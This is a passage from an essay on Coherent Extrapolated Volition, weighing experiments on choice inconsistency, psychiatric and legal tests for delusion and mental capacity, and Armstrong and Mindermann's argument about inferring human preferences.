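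Extrapolation is supposed to remove inconsistencies as well as false beliefs. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, wrote in 1954 that he had corrected an error by reversing one of his own preferences. He granted that preferences can't be in error in one important sense, but thought they can be in a subtler sense.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether people would see their own inconsistencies as errors. They first showed 110 people, mostly students, six rules of consistent choice and asked whether they wanted each rule to make a decision for them. One was transitivity, which requires that someone who chooses A over B and B over C also choose A over C. About 85 per cent accepted each rule. To check that people weren't accepting whatever they saw, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, and only about 10 per cent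 accepted those.

The participants then chose between lotteries that tended to make people break the rules. For example, somebody might prefer a 40 per cent chance of $6 to a 20 per cent chance of $10, but switch to the $10 lottery when the experimenter adds a third option, a 20 per cent chance of $7. The new option is worse than the $10 lottery, so it shouldn't make a difference. People who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't.

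Finally, the researchers showed people each choice that broke a rule they had accepted. People could change the choice, give up the rule, do both or do neither. They changed the choice to fit the rule in 47 per cent of cases, gave up the rule in 13 per cent and left the inconsistency in place in 37 per cent.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment resembles CEV's clause about being more the people we wished we were, because participants judged their choices by a standard they had picked themselves. When they resolved a conflict between the two, they usually changed the choice to fit the standard. But they left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved, even after somebody had pointed them out. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect this was partly because people were tired, which wouldn't affect an imagined person with unlimited patience.

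In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They thought the absurd opposite rules had made the sensible ones look better than they deserved. They also objected that the original experiment let people revise only when they had accepted a rule and then broken it, which left out anyone who had rejected the rule from the start. Their 237 participants saw only the sensible rules, and everyone could revise everything.

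Herweg and colleagues also chose lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules. In one problem, the computer draws a number from 1 to 100. The first lottery offers a 20 per cent chance of €30 and a 42 per cent chance of €9. The second also offers a 20 per cent chance of €30, but only a 38 per cent chance of €9, so the first is better. But for 20 of the 100 numbers, the first lottery pays nothing and the second pays €30. Someone who would be miserable to miss that €30 might choose the second lottery even knowing that the first offers better chances.

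In about a quarter of the cases in this experiment, people broke a rule and the violation had a clear interpretation. In roughly 70 per cent of these, people kept breaking the rule and didn't want it to determine their choices, so the researchers classed the violation as intentional. The other 30 per cent were mistakes that people corrected. The exception was the rule against choosing the worse lottery, for which mistakes and intentional violations were about equally common.

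The man who fears regret shows why CEV shouldn't be too quick to correct people's choices. He has chosen badly if only money counts, but he may have chosen what he really prefers if his regret is part of the outcome. An AI that changed his choice to fit the rule would be assuming, without his agreement, that his feelings about missing the prize don't matter.

Some people may also keep breaking a rule because they don't see how it applies. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's results and repeated part of the experiment with 451 people. They found that people regarded violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the rule about adding an irrelevant option. They suggest that the other rules may be too complicated for people to recognise a violation even when someone shows it to them. Thinking faster would help those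 people but would not affect the man who has understood the rule and rejects it.

These results are fairly encouraging for simple circular preferences like Yudkowsky's pizza example, since people do seem to want to escape them. They also support his worry that the answer may depend on how someone explains the problem. Nielsen and Rehbeck called the rules "decision rules" and told people when their choices were inconsistent with them. Herweg and colleagues called them "choice assistants" and only mentioned what the assistant would have chosen. The two experiments differed in too many ways to attribute the difference in results to wording alone, but an AI that asked people to correct themselves would have to choose some wording.

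### Why ordinary correction is a weak guide

These studies can't be combined into a single estimate of how often correcting an error also removes a preference. The hospital studies measured approval of a past decision, often without checking what patients now believed. The conspiracy experiments measured beliefs carefully but revealed less about what people wanted for its own sake. The immigration experiments measured both beliefs and preferences, and preferences hardly changed when beliefs did. In the lottery experiments, nobody had a false belief about the prizes, and the preferences concerned a few dollars or euros.

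As you would expect, the preferences that changed most were those that depended on a mistaken belief, such as a patient's refusal of medication because he thinks he isn't ill. The 83 per cent approval rate is therefore evidence about people whose wishes resemble Fred's request for box A. We can infer little from it about the man with the matchstick cathedral, who has no comparable belief to correct.

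A partial correction can also make a preference look less dependent on a mistaken belief than it is. Consider the man who drives to a spring every Saturday because he thinks there is lead in his tap water. If he would pay £50 to avoid drinking lead for a week, and the drive costs him £5 in petrol and time, the drive is worthwhile as long as he thinks the chance of lead is above 5 ÷ 50, or 10 per cent. He starts out 80 per cent sure. A conversation that reduces his belief by a fifth leaves him 64 per cent sure, so he will still drive to the spring next Saturday.

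A researcher would record that his belief had weakened but his preference hadn't changed, and might conclude that he just likes the drive. But if a laboratory convinced him that the chance was 1 per cent, he would stay at home. A preference that survives a correction researchers can manage in an afternoon may still depend entirely on a belief. This makes the immigration experiments less discouraging for the hopeful view than they first appear.

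Full information could also have bad effects that smaller corrections don't reveal. The experiments usually correct one false belief at a time, but CEV would correct all of them, including any that keep people from behaving badly, such as Snodgrass's belief that a god is watching. No experimenter would test this by telling a hostile man that he had greatly overestimated his chance of being caught.

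The researchers also weren't looking for people like Caligula. They recruited patients, students and online respondents, most of whom presumably had fairly ordinary values. If only one person in ten thousand had a cruel wish that would survive any amount of correction, a study of 2,000 people would have about an 82 per cent chance of including no such person.

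## How psychiatry and law separate a delusion from an unusual value

Psychiatrists and judges regularly have to decide whether a strange wish comes from a mistake or from what the person values. If they get it wrong, they may force treatment on a patient who merely has unusual priorities, or let another die because of a belief she would have given up a month later. They developed their tests for patients, but CEV would have to sort people's wishes in much the same way.

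### What counts as a delusion

The glossary of DSM-5, the diagnostic manual American psychiatrists use, defines a delusion as a false belief about external reality, based on incorrect inference. The person holds it firmly despite obvious proof that it is wrong and despite what almost everyone else believes, and other members of his culture don't ordinarily accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) lists objections to nearly every part of this definition. For example, someone who believes he has no bodily organs seems deluded, but his belief isn't about external reality.

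A delusional belief can also be true. *Three Challenges from Delusion for Theories of Autonomy* (Fulford and Radoilska, 2012) describes Mr A, a publican who told his doctor that his wife was unfaithful. His evidence included a change in her washing day and in the pattern of cars parked in the street. The doctor and a psychiatrist diagnosed delusions of infidelity, although they knew his wife had had an affair.

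Mr A's diagnosis depended on how he reasoned, not on whether his conclusion was correct. If CEV gave him more knowledge, he would have better evidence for the same belief, so he would presumably still want to do the same thing about the affair.

Another patient, Mr MI, tried to kill himself because he believed that he was mentally ill and that mentally ill people get "put away". A psychiatrist diagnosed a delusion of mental illness. If delusions have to be false, this diagnosis contradicts itself, because having the delusion would make him mentally ill and his belief true. Mr MI accepted ordinary reassurance that nobody would put him away, and the staff no longer thought him at risk. Apparently they could remove his reason for wanting to die without first curing the delusion. This is encouraging for CEV, because a deluded person's worst wish may depend on a more ordinary belief that he is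 willing to correct.

In its chapter on schizophrenia, DSM-5 describes delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence, and doesn't require them to be false. *I was trying to save the world* (2025), a paper about people who practise Buddhist meditation, quotes the same wording from the revised manual, DSM-5-TR. But many people hold political or religious beliefs just as firmly. According to the website Improving MI Practices, the manual warns that a delusion can be hard to distinguish from a strongly held idea. The difference depends partly on how convinced the person remains despite clear evidence against the belief.

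The glossary definition also covers some value judgements, but a false belief involving one counts as a delusion only when the judgement is "so extreme as to defy credibility". Fulford and Radoilska's example is Mr ED, a severely depressed postman who forgot to give his children their pocket money one weekend. He thought this was a terrible sin and said that his family would be better off if he were dead. He was right about what he had done, but Fulford and Radoilska call his judgement of it an evaluative delusion. They note that doctors could have treated him against his will, just as they could have treated a man who believed he had caused a war.

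CEV has no rule against extreme judgements, but it might still correct Mr ED by his own standards. If a colleague had forgotten his children's pocket money, Mr ED would probably have told him not to worry. If so, he is judging himself by a standard he doesn't apply to anyone else. But a man who sincerely thought every forgetful father deserved to die would be consistent. A psychiatrist could say that this man's judgement was too extreme to be credible, whereas the AI would have to find a fact, or one of the man's own ideals, that counted against it.

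### Beliefs that other people share

A person is more likely to receive a diagnosis if they are alone in their belief than if they learned it from their neighbours. The number of people who share a belief matters even more in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's manual. Its definition of a delusion, given in CISMeF's *ICD-11 code : MB26.0*, begins with a belief that is "demonstrably untrue or not shared by others". The "or" means that a belief nobody can disprove may qualify if nobody else holds it. Johns Hopkins Guides' *Delusions* is more cautious, and advises doctors to consider carefully before applying the term to beliefs whose truth nobody can know with reasonable certainty.

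Exempting shared beliefs makes sense because people learn most of what they believe from those around them, so a man who picks up a strange belief in his village may have nothing wrong with him. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* quotes the philosopher Dominic Murphy, who makes a similar point about what we expect of normal human development. It is easy to find people who agree that God speaks to human beings, as *Forensic Psychiatry versus the Varieties of Delusion-Like Belief* (2020) notes, but much harder to find anyone who agrees that God has made you the Messiah. If nobody shares a man's belief, something unusual may well have produced it.

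But nobody has established how many people must share a belief before it stops being a delusion. The same commentary discusses people who believe that a hidden network is following them, harassing them and controlling their minds, which they call gang stalking. Individually, they look like textbook cases of paranoia, but they have found each other online and formed a subculture that shares the belief. If the exemption applied to them, a person could stop counting as deluded by joining a forum, without having better evidence or reasoning.

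Psychiatrists had similar trouble with Anders Breivik, the Norwegian mass murderer. The first evaluators thought his beliefs were bizarre and took them as symptoms of schizophrenia. After a public outcry, a reassessment found that his beliefs matched those of right-wing racist groups. But Breivik had also claimed to be the commander of the Knights Templar and the future regent of Norway, and there was no evidence that anyone else believed that. He may have built private delusions into a political creed that other people shared.

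CEV doesn't need this exemption for shared beliefs, because the AI would correct a false belief whether one person held it or a billion did. It would remove many wishes that no psychiatrist would treat, such as a whole village's wish to drive out a witch. The exemption makes sense for doctors, since having learned something false isn't an illness. But an AI that corrected only what psychiatrists call delusions would leave most of the shared errors that have led people to do terrible things, including what many of Hitler's followers believed about Jews.

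### Overvalued ideas

DSM-5 distinguishes delusions from overvalued ideas, which are unreasonable beliefs that the person can admit might be false. Overvalued ideas occur in anorexia, hypochondria and body dysmorphic disorder, in which someone becomes preoccupied with a supposed flaw in their appearance. For example, a woman with anorexia may think she is fat when she is dangerously thin, but admit that her sister might see her more accurately.

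The term "overvalued idea" used to be broader. Carl Wernicke, the psychiatrist usually credited with the concept, thought several people could share an overvalued idea, whereas DSM-5 excludes beliefs that the person's culture accepts. The psychiatrist Karl Jaspers thought such ideas were not altogether different from strong political or religious convictions. According to *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* (2025), he considered them understandable given the person's personality and background, whereas true delusions were not understandable in this way and indicated disease.

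Rahman and colleagues have proposed a further category, the extreme overvalued belief, which a person shares with a group, relishes and defends, and may become violent over. When they asked evaluators to classify twelve written cases, the evaluators agreed almost perfectly. *Forensic Psychiatry versus the Varieties of Delusion-Like Belief* objects that the cases contained obvious clues, such as patients with delusions who also heard voices. In earlier research, agreement about delusions averaged 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Experts can therefore often recognise a delusion, but they disagree too much for an AI to treat their verdict as final.

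Someone with an overvalued idea should be easier for CEV to help, since he can still consider that he might be wrong. But "overvalued" can refer either to how confident he is or to how much he cares. A man may be right that his nose is slightly crooked and still think about nothing else. He couldn't work out how much it should matter by learning more facts about his nose.

### Capacity and unwise decisions

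A court that rules on whether someone may refuse treatment has to decide whether he has the capacity to make that choice. It can do this without settling whether he has a delusion. The test that the Maudsley researchers used required patients to understand the information they were given and to appreciate how it applied to them. A man who can explain why an infection is fatal without antibiotics, but refuses to believe that he has the infection, understands the information without appreciating how it applies to him.

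England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets a slightly different test. A person is unable to make a decision if an impairment or disturbance of his mind or brain prevents him from understanding the relevant information, retaining it, using or weighing it, or communicating his choice. Courts presume that people have capacity unless someone shows that they probably don't, and assess capacity separately for each decision. Under section 1, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide merely because he makes an unwise decision.

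A judge who follows the Act examines how a patient reaches a decision and does not judge the patient's priorities. In *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (2015), Mr Justice MacDonald had to decide whether a woman he called C could refuse dialysis. A suicide attempt had badly damaged her kidneys, and she would almost certainly die without it. One of her doctors estimated that her kidneys had an 85 to 95 per cent chance of recovering, which would fall below 20 per cent if they hadn't recovered within three months.

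C, who was about 50, had built her life around beauty, money, men and living what she called a "sparkly" life. She had married four times, and thought it entirely reasonable to leave a husband whose fortunes had declined. When doctors found she had breast cancer, she told her daughter she was almost glad because the timing was right, and she refused a medicine because it made her fat. She then lost her home, her business and a long relationship within a few months. Her family supported her decision to refuse dialysis.

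Two psychiatrists thought C lacked capacity because she couldn't accept her good prognosis or imagine a future in which she had recovered. She told one of them that there was only "a tiny sliver of hope". A third psychiatrist thought she had capacity. She told him she knew she could get better but didn't want to, because she had lost everything she had worked for. However, she had taken an opioid painkiller about two hours earlier. MacDonald found serious shortcomings in this psychiatrist's report and called the case finely balanced, but he decided that C had capacity and dismissed the hospital's application.

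It isn't clear how much C's refusal depended on a false belief. If she refused only because she expected to need dialysis forever, accepting the doctors' prognosis should have changed her mind. But recovery wouldn't have restored her youth or wealth, and her statements to the third psychiatrist suggest she would have refused even if she had been certain to recover. An AI extrapolating her volition could also consider that she had long said she would not let herself grow old.

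MacDonald explained that someone able to weigh information may choose to give it no weight. A patient who can't take in a good prognosis lacks an ability that the law requires, but one who takes it in and doesn't care has made a decision, even if her doctors regret it. These patients can be hard to tell apart because both hear that they will probably recover and both refuse treatment. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *A capacity masterclass from MacDonald J*, MacDonald's summary of the law was influential, and he updated it in 2023 after a Supreme Court decision.

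### Patients who don't believe their doctors

Sudiksha Thirumalesh was 19 and had a rare, incurable mitochondrial disease. She depended on a breathing machine and dialysis, and her doctors thought she was dying and should have palliative care. According to Practical Ethics, she accepted that her chance of recovery was no more than 50 per cent, but didn't think her condition was as grave as her doctors said. She wanted to explore experimental treatment abroad.

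Mrs Justice Roberts held that Thirumalesh lacked capacity because of this "delusion", as Hill Dickinson's *The relevance of a person's belief in their illness and prognosis* reports. The expert witnesses had all thought she had capacity. Thirumalesh died in September 2023, and the Court of Appeal overturned the ruling in July 2024.

Mental Health Law Online's *Hemachandran v Thirumalesh [2024] EWCA Civ 896* explains that the judge was wrong to treat Thirumalesh's disbelief as settling whether she had capacity. Someone who rejects an objectively verifiable medical consensus may be unable to understand or weigh the information, but this doesn't follow automatically. Wheeler's *Testing mental capacity* quotes Lady Justice King's conclusion that Thirumalesh had capacity and therefore had her wish to "die trying to live".

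*Capacity, insight and professional cultures* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2025) pairs this decision with a later one about insight, CT v Lambeth. Psychiatrists often use "insight" to mean a patient's recognition that he is ill. If disbelief alone isn't enough for a finding of incapacity, a patient who denies that he is ill may still be able to make his own decision.

Even if Thirumalesh was wrong about her chances, her choice may not have depended on them. Someone who will try anything rather than accept certain death would choose experimental treatment as readily with a one in a hundred chance as with a one in two chance. To show that her preference depended on her beliefs about her chances, one would have to show that she would have accepted palliative care if she had believed her doctors.

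A false belief is more likely to remove capacity when it affects almost everything the person has to consider. In *Lioubov Macpherson v Sunderland City Council* (2025), Mrs Justice Theis describes a mother who believed that the professionals caring for her daughter, who had a diagnosis of schizophrenia, were corrupt and conspiring to torture her. Macpherson published videos and recordings of her daughter despite court orders, and a judge sentenced Macpherson to four months in prison. When she appealed, her own lawyers doubted whether she had the capacity to conduct the case.

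Macpherson declined to meet the psychiatrist, so he assessed her from documents. He thought she was highly intelligent and articulate but probably had a delusional disorder. Because her distrust extended to the courts, he concluded that she couldn't weigh the information she needed for her appeal. In December 2024, the Court of Appeal found reason to believe she lacked capacity, made an interim declaration on that basis, and referred the question of her capacity to the Court of Protection.

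Macpherson asked the psychiatrist why her decision wasn't simply unwise, and he answered that she couldn't use and weigh the information. He also accepted that persecutory beliefs remove capacity only if they interfere with the information relevant to a decision. The difficulty is that someone who sincerely thinks a court is corrupt has a reason to defy it.

If the psychiatrist was right, this would be a relatively easy case for CEV. He thought Macpherson acted out of love for her daughter, and nobody considered that love a mistake. An AI could correct her beliefs about the conspiracy without changing the love. She might then want her daughter to stay with the people she had been fighting, although she might still prefer to have her at home.

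### Anorexia and the wish to lose a limb

Capacity tests work less well when someone accepts all the facts and still wants something that will destroy her, as Allan Gibbard's imagined woman with anorexia does. She has no delusion, and if she is right about how thin she is, she may not have an overvalued idea either.

Under the English Act, a doctor could argue that the patient lacked capacity because she was unable to use or weigh what she knew. This could be true if her fear of gaining weight was so strong that nothing else could influence her. But people with very strong values can behave the same way. A hunger striker may understand exactly what will happen to him and still refuse every meal, and we don't usually conclude that he can't weigh the information.

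If the woman reaches the weight she was aiming for, feels no better and sets a lower target, her wish resembles what Yudkowsky calls muddle, because getting what she wanted didn't satisfy her. The AI would then have a reason to doubt her request that didn't depend on anyone else's opinion of thinness. The AI would not have this reason if she were content at her chosen weight.

Starvation can also affect how a person thinks, so it seems fair for the AI to imagine her well fed before asking what she wants. But if eating properly made her care less about thinness, the AI would have to decide whether food had improved her reasoning or changed her values. The woman whose medication reduced her desire for adventure raised the same problem.

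People with a rare condition called body integrity dysphoria may want a surgeon to remove a healthy limb. A man who wants to lose his left leg needn't hold any false beliefs. Unlike AR with her paralysed arm, he knows that the leg is his and that it works, but it feels to him as if it shouldn't be there.

What CEV would do depends on why he wants the operation. If he wants his distress to end, amputation is only a means, like Fred's box A, and he might prefer a pill that made the leg feel like part of him. But if he wants to be a man with one leg, the pill would remove his wish instead of satisfying it. He might refuse it for the same reason most people would refuse a pill to stop them loving their children.

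As with Mr A., his gratitude afterwards wouldn't show which option was right, since he might be equally delighted with the operation or the pill.

### Whether an illness can disqualify a value

One could discount the anorexic woman's preference because her illness caused it. On this view, a value is pathological if it comes from a mental disorder, and a doctor who overrides it is protecting the patient from her illness. This argument is most convincing when the value is new. If she had loved food and planned to become a chef before she fell ill, the doctor could appeal to those earlier values.

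The objection is that every value has causes. A man may fear God because his parents did, and a woman may become more patient after a head injury. If we discounted every value a person didn't choose, few would be left. Someone who wants to discount only the values caused by illness has to explain why illness differs from upbringing or luck.

If he says that illness produces harmful values, he is judging the values themselves, as Parfit did, and could condemn a harmful value that had nothing to do with illness. If he instead says that illness produces abnormal values, he could condemn the grass counter's interest merely because few people share it.

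The explanation can also be circular. If a doctor diagnoses anorexia partly because a woman values thinness above everything else, the diagnosis does little to explain why she does. C's psychiatrists had a similar problem. The two who thought she lacked capacity linked this to a possible personality disorder. But one accepted that her belief system could explain her behaviour instead, and said psychiatrists had no validated way to establish what a normal personality was. The other was cautious about saying whether the cause was a disorder or plain stubbornness.

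A better reason for discounting a value is that the person herself rejects it. If the anorexic woman wants to be free of her desire for thinness, CEV can treat it like Fred's hatred. This test doesn't require a theory of which causes are healthy, but it gives the AI no reason to discount a value that someone has held all her life and is glad to have, even if a psychiatrist can name the disorder that produced it.

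Fulford and Radoilska are more concerned with autonomy, by which they mean the ability to form intentions and act on them over time. They think this helps explain why true beliefs and value judgements can count as delusions. But delusions don't always make people less effective. They discuss Simon, an American lawyer whose colleagues threatened him with a malpractice case. He prayed in front of an open Bible, found that candle wax had marked certain words, and concluded that God had chosen him for a special role.

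Simon's belief fitted a standard description of a delusion, but the messages he found in the wax encouraged him to fight the case and guided how he ran it. He defended himself, won and went on to make a great deal of money. Under the DSM criteria that Fulford and Radoilska quote, a diagnosis of schizophrenia requires a marked decline in work, relationships or self-care, whereas Simon's work had improved.

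If this success is what distinguishes Simon from a patient who needs treatment, we need to define success. It could mean achieving what one's society admires, but that standard would endanger people with unpopular views, such as the political dissidents whom Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed with "delusions of reconstruction". It could instead mean achieving one's own aims. But a woman may have learned from years of mistreatment to despise herself, and her aims may reflect that. Requiring aims to be worthwhile would address her case, but someone else would then have to judge them. Fulford and Radoilska find none of these answers fully satisfactory.

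CEV comes closest to judging people by their own aims. It would correct Simon's belief about the wax, and he would presumably still want to win his case. It could also help the woman who despises herself if her contempt rests on false beliefs, or if she would lose it by growing up among kinder people. If neither is true, the AI would have to find something else in her that conflicts with the contempt, or leave it alone.

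Fulford and Radoilska quote the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's warning that people can claim to speak for someone's "real" self in order to ignore what that person actually wants and to bully them. An AI acting on C's extrapolated volition could do this even if it intended to help her. C's doctors had to persuade a judge that she couldn't decide for herself, and they failed.

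## Whether a model of a person can separate false beliefs from values

C's psychiatrists had to rely on what she told them. An AI carrying out CEV would have a detailed model of her mind, but it would still need to tell the beliefs in that model from the values before it could work out which of her wishes depended on mistakes. Loynd doubted that people contain any such division.

### Four people who avoid the tap

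Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee would each pay £5 to get out of drinking a glass of tap water.

Ann thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the water contains a poison that would make her sick for a day. She would pay £10 to avoid being sick, so avoiding the water is worth

0.5 × £10 = £5.

Ben is sure the water is safe. He dislikes tap water itself, and nothing he could learn about its contents would change that. Cal believes what Ann believes and dislikes being sick as much as she does, but he ignores any evidence that the water isn't poisoned. Dee dislikes tap water as Ben does, but she is embarrassed about being fussy, so she tells everyone there is an even chance that it's poisoned.

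A laboratory then tests the water and clears it. The test is 99 times likelier to clear safe water than poisoned water, so Ann's odds of poison fall from 1 to 1 to 1 to 99, which is a 1 per cent chance. Her price falls with them:

0.01 × £10 = £0.10.

The other three would still pay £5. Ben has learned nothing new, Cal says the laboratory made a mistake, and so does Dee.

If an AI informed people and kept whatever wishes survived, it would remove Ann's wish and keep the rest. It would treat Cal, who is deluded, the same as Ben, who is eccentric, even though Cal only wants what Ann wants, which is not to be sick. An AI could make the opposite mistake by assuming that anyone whose wish survived must be deluded, and so remove Ben's harmless dislike.

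### Bets, surprise and advice

The AI could try asking for more than one price. Suppose it sells a ticket that pays £10 if a volunteer drinks the water and falls ill, and also asks what each person would pay to avoid a glass of water that was certainly pure. If everyone answered honestly, they would give these amounts:

| Person | To avoid the water, before the test | To avoid the water, after the test | For the ticket, after the test | To avoid pure water |
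|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | £5 | £0.10 | £0.10 | Nothing |
| Ben | £5 | £5 | Nothing | £5 |
| Cal | £5 | £5 | £5 | Nothing |
| Dee | £5 | £5 | Nothing | £5 |

The ticket distinguishes Cal from Ben, because Cal expects the volunteer to fall ill half the time and Ben doesn't expect it at all. Ben and Dee give the same answers throughout, since they differ only in what they tell people.

Bets work less well when Cal's delusion is more elaborate. If he thinks the laboratory is covering up the poison, he may expect it to cover up the volunteer's illness too. He would then look like Ben, because he would refuse to buy a ticket he expects never to pay. Dee may also be mistaken for Cal if she buys a ticket for £5 to avoid exposing her story.

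What Cal would pay for the ticket depends partly on whose illness the bet is about. If it paid out when Cal himself fell ill, the money might be less useful to him. If a pound is worth half as much to him when he is sick, he would pay at most £3.33, and an observer who ignored this would conclude that he thought the chance of poison was only a third. Betting on a volunteer's illness avoids this problem, but a kind man who thinks the water may be poisonous will want to stop the volunteer, not make money out of him.

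People also choose carelessly. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) analyses experiments in which people chose between two cages, and infers from their choices the probabilities they had in mind. A participant might misjudge the probability, or judge it correctly and then choose erratically, and both errors affect his choices in similar ways. One can recover his beliefs by assuming that he makes only the second kind of error, but even then a person with correct beliefs and very erratic choices can be hard to recognise.

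Surprise is harder to fake than a bet. If the volunteer collapsed, Ben would be astonished, but Cal would be less surprised because he had half expected it. Dee might be the most astonished, because she would have just learned that her story was true. But the AI would have to make somebody ill or stage a convincing collapse, and most people would be startled to see that whatever they had expected. A healthy volunteer would be less informative, because Cal thought that outcome equally likely and might not be very surprised. He could also say that the poison works slowly.

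The AI could also watch what people tell their guests. Ann now says the water is fine, and Ben says guests should drink it if they like it. Cal warns them. Dee does too if anyone is listening, but she may fill her children's bottles from the tap when nobody is. This is useful evidence against Dee, because she has little reason to risk her children's health. It's weaker evidence about the others. A selfish Cal might not bother to warn anyone, and Ben might offer his guests lemonade instead because he can't imagine that anyone enjoys tap water.

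### "Would you drink it if it were pure?"

The answer to this question comes closest to the information CEV requires. If Cal would happily drink pure water, his wish depends on a false belief and should disappear when the AI corrects that belief. Ben would still refuse, because he already thinks the water is pure.

Cal may refuse to answer the question, though, saying that the water isn't pure and that he won't discuss fairy tales, much as Fred refused to discuss box B. Or he may answer sincerely but be wrong. After ten years of thinking about poison whenever he turns on a tap, he might find that he can't swallow pure water either. Correcting the false belief would then no longer remove the dislike it had caused, as Brandt's theory would predict.

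Dee lies and says she would love a glass of pure water, because admitting that she would refuse it would show everyone that the poison was an excuse.

Economists have the same trouble with surveys, because people say they would pay for things that they then don't buy. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) gives conditions under which researchers can use such answers even if they are biased. The answers must still reveal the hidden characteristics that affect people's real choices. Researchers can then estimate how a change in circumstances would affect what people choose, though they can generally estimate only a range if the answers come from one group and the choices from another. This might help with Cal if he tends to exaggerate. It wouldn't help with Dee, because her answers conceal the characteristic that explains her choices.

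### A reason or an excuse

The commenter who first defended Hitler's extrapolated volition made an exception for insanity that false beliefs merely justify. Dee fits that exception. Cal and Dee say the same thing about poison and suffer the same consequences, but if the AI corrected that belief, Cal would drink the water, while Dee would find another excuse not to.

Dee's belief could be an excuse even if she is sincere, because she may have told the story so often that she now believes it. The amount she would pay is a better guide to whether the belief matters. She would pay £5 because of her dislike alone, and £10 if a sincere belief in the poison also had its full effect. If she still pays £5, the belief adds nothing. If she pays £7, the belief accounts for £2 and the dislike for the rest. An AI that corrected the belief should leave her with a wish she would pay £5 for, so it doesn't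 have to classify the whole wish as either a false belief or a value.

People with a reason and people with an excuse also tend to respond differently to contrary evidence. When the laboratory publishes its results, Cal still believes in the poison and trusts the laboratory less, while Dee may drop the claim about poison and start complaining about chlorine. An antisemite who defended a single claim about Jews against all the evidence would resemble Cal, and one who replaced each refuted claim with a new one would resemble Dee. But many people do both, and Cal might also start complaining about chlorine if he got tired of arguing about the laboratory.

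Another clue is whether someone wants to find out. Suppose bottled water costs £4 a glass, and Ann hasn't yet heard about the test, which clears safe water 99 times in 100 and poisoned water once in 100. Without the test, she buys the bottle. With it, there is an even chance that the laboratory clears the water, in which case she drinks from the tap at an expected cost of £0.10. Otherwise she buys the bottle. Her average cost is

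0.5 × £0.10 + 0.5 × £4 = £2.05,

so the test is worth £1.95 to her. It is worth nothing to Dee, who will buy the bottle in any case and might pay to keep the result out of the local paper. If Cal thinks of himself as a reasonable man, he may offer as much as Ann does. His offer would show that his wish is meant to depend on the facts, even though he ignores them when they arrive. Unfortunately, a Cal who already distrusts the laboratory would offer nothing and look like Dee.

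### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

The tests have all relied on unstated assumptions, such as that nobody enjoys losing bets. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that some assumptions of this kind are unavoidable.

The model divides a person into a reward, which is what he values, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains everything that affects how well he pursues what he values, including his biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. Cal's fear of being sick belongs in his reward, and his belief about the poison belongs in his planner. Ben's dislike of tap water belongs in his reward.

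Armstrong and Mindermann then make the observer's job as easy as possible. They suppose that he already knows what the person would do in every situation, so he has nothing more to learn by watching. He only has to find a planner and a reward that together produce the behaviour:

planner(reward) = behaviour.

Any reward can explain a person's behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. The sensible explanation of Cal's behaviour is that he wants to avoid being sick and wrongly believes the tap water is poisoned. Another is that he has excellent judgement, dislikes tap water for its own sake, enjoys losing money on tickets and likes to frighten his guests. This also fits every bet and warning he has made. More tests would not rule it out, because any new result could be explained by adding to the things that Cal supposedly enjoys.

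Armstrong and Mindermann give three even stranger explanations that fit anyone. One is that the person wants nothing, and his planner produces his behaviour regardless. Another is that he is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what he does at each moment. The last is that he hates doing what he does, but his planner always selects the worst option. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that also fits. For example, Cal might want to be poisoned but have a planner that pursues the opposite of what he wants.

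An AI with no idea which reward was correct couldn't avoid the risk of doing badly either. Whatever it did, its shortfall from the best possible outcome under some reward would be at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest theory that fits the evidence, as scientists often do, doesn't select the sensible explanation of a person's behavior. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce each planner and reward. Saying that Cal is afraid of poison seems simpler than saying that he enjoys losing bets about it, but it may not be simpler by that measure.

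Suppose it takes a million bits to describe everything Cal would do. The explanation that he wants nothing needs those million bits plus perhaps a hundred more for an instruction to follow them. The sensible explanation can't be much shorter than a million bits either, because it must also reproduce all of Cal's behaviour. But it must then specify which parts of that behaviour are mistakes and how bad each one is. If that takes another 10,000 bits, the sensible explanation is 9,900 bits longer than the absurd one. Under the usual rule, each extra bit halves an explanation's initial probability, so the absurd one starts out far more probable.

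Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation needs many extra bits, but they didn't prove it, and they call this part of the argument mostly qualitative. Their evidence is that people's errors are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's errors would have to include such details. People also disagree about which choices are errors, and may change their minds when the questions come in a different order. An explanation that settles these disagreements has to contain information that isn't in the behaviour.

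The argument about opposites doesn't depend on this. A very short instruction can turn a sensible explanation into its opposite by reversing both the reward and the planner. So even if "Cal fears poison" were the simplest explanation, "Cal longs for poison and gets everything backwards" would be almost as simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which a single zero stands for the sensible explanation, which would then be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann set such languages aside as unreasonable because the inventor would have to know the answer already. They also tried counting a program's running time, but the problem remained.

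People can still understand each other. We often decide that a friend has made a mistake, and other friends often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could derive them from observation alone.

Some of these assumptions seem safe. Hardly anyone wants to be poisoned, so an AI could reasonably ignore the possibility that Cal does. The assumption that decides between Cal and Ben is less safe. If the AI assumes that nobody dislikes pure water for its own sake, it will treat Ben as deluded. If it assumes that people generally know what they are talking about, it may treat Cal as a man with a strange taste. By choosing these assumptions, the AI's designers could affect which wishes it removes without writing a list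 of insane wishes.

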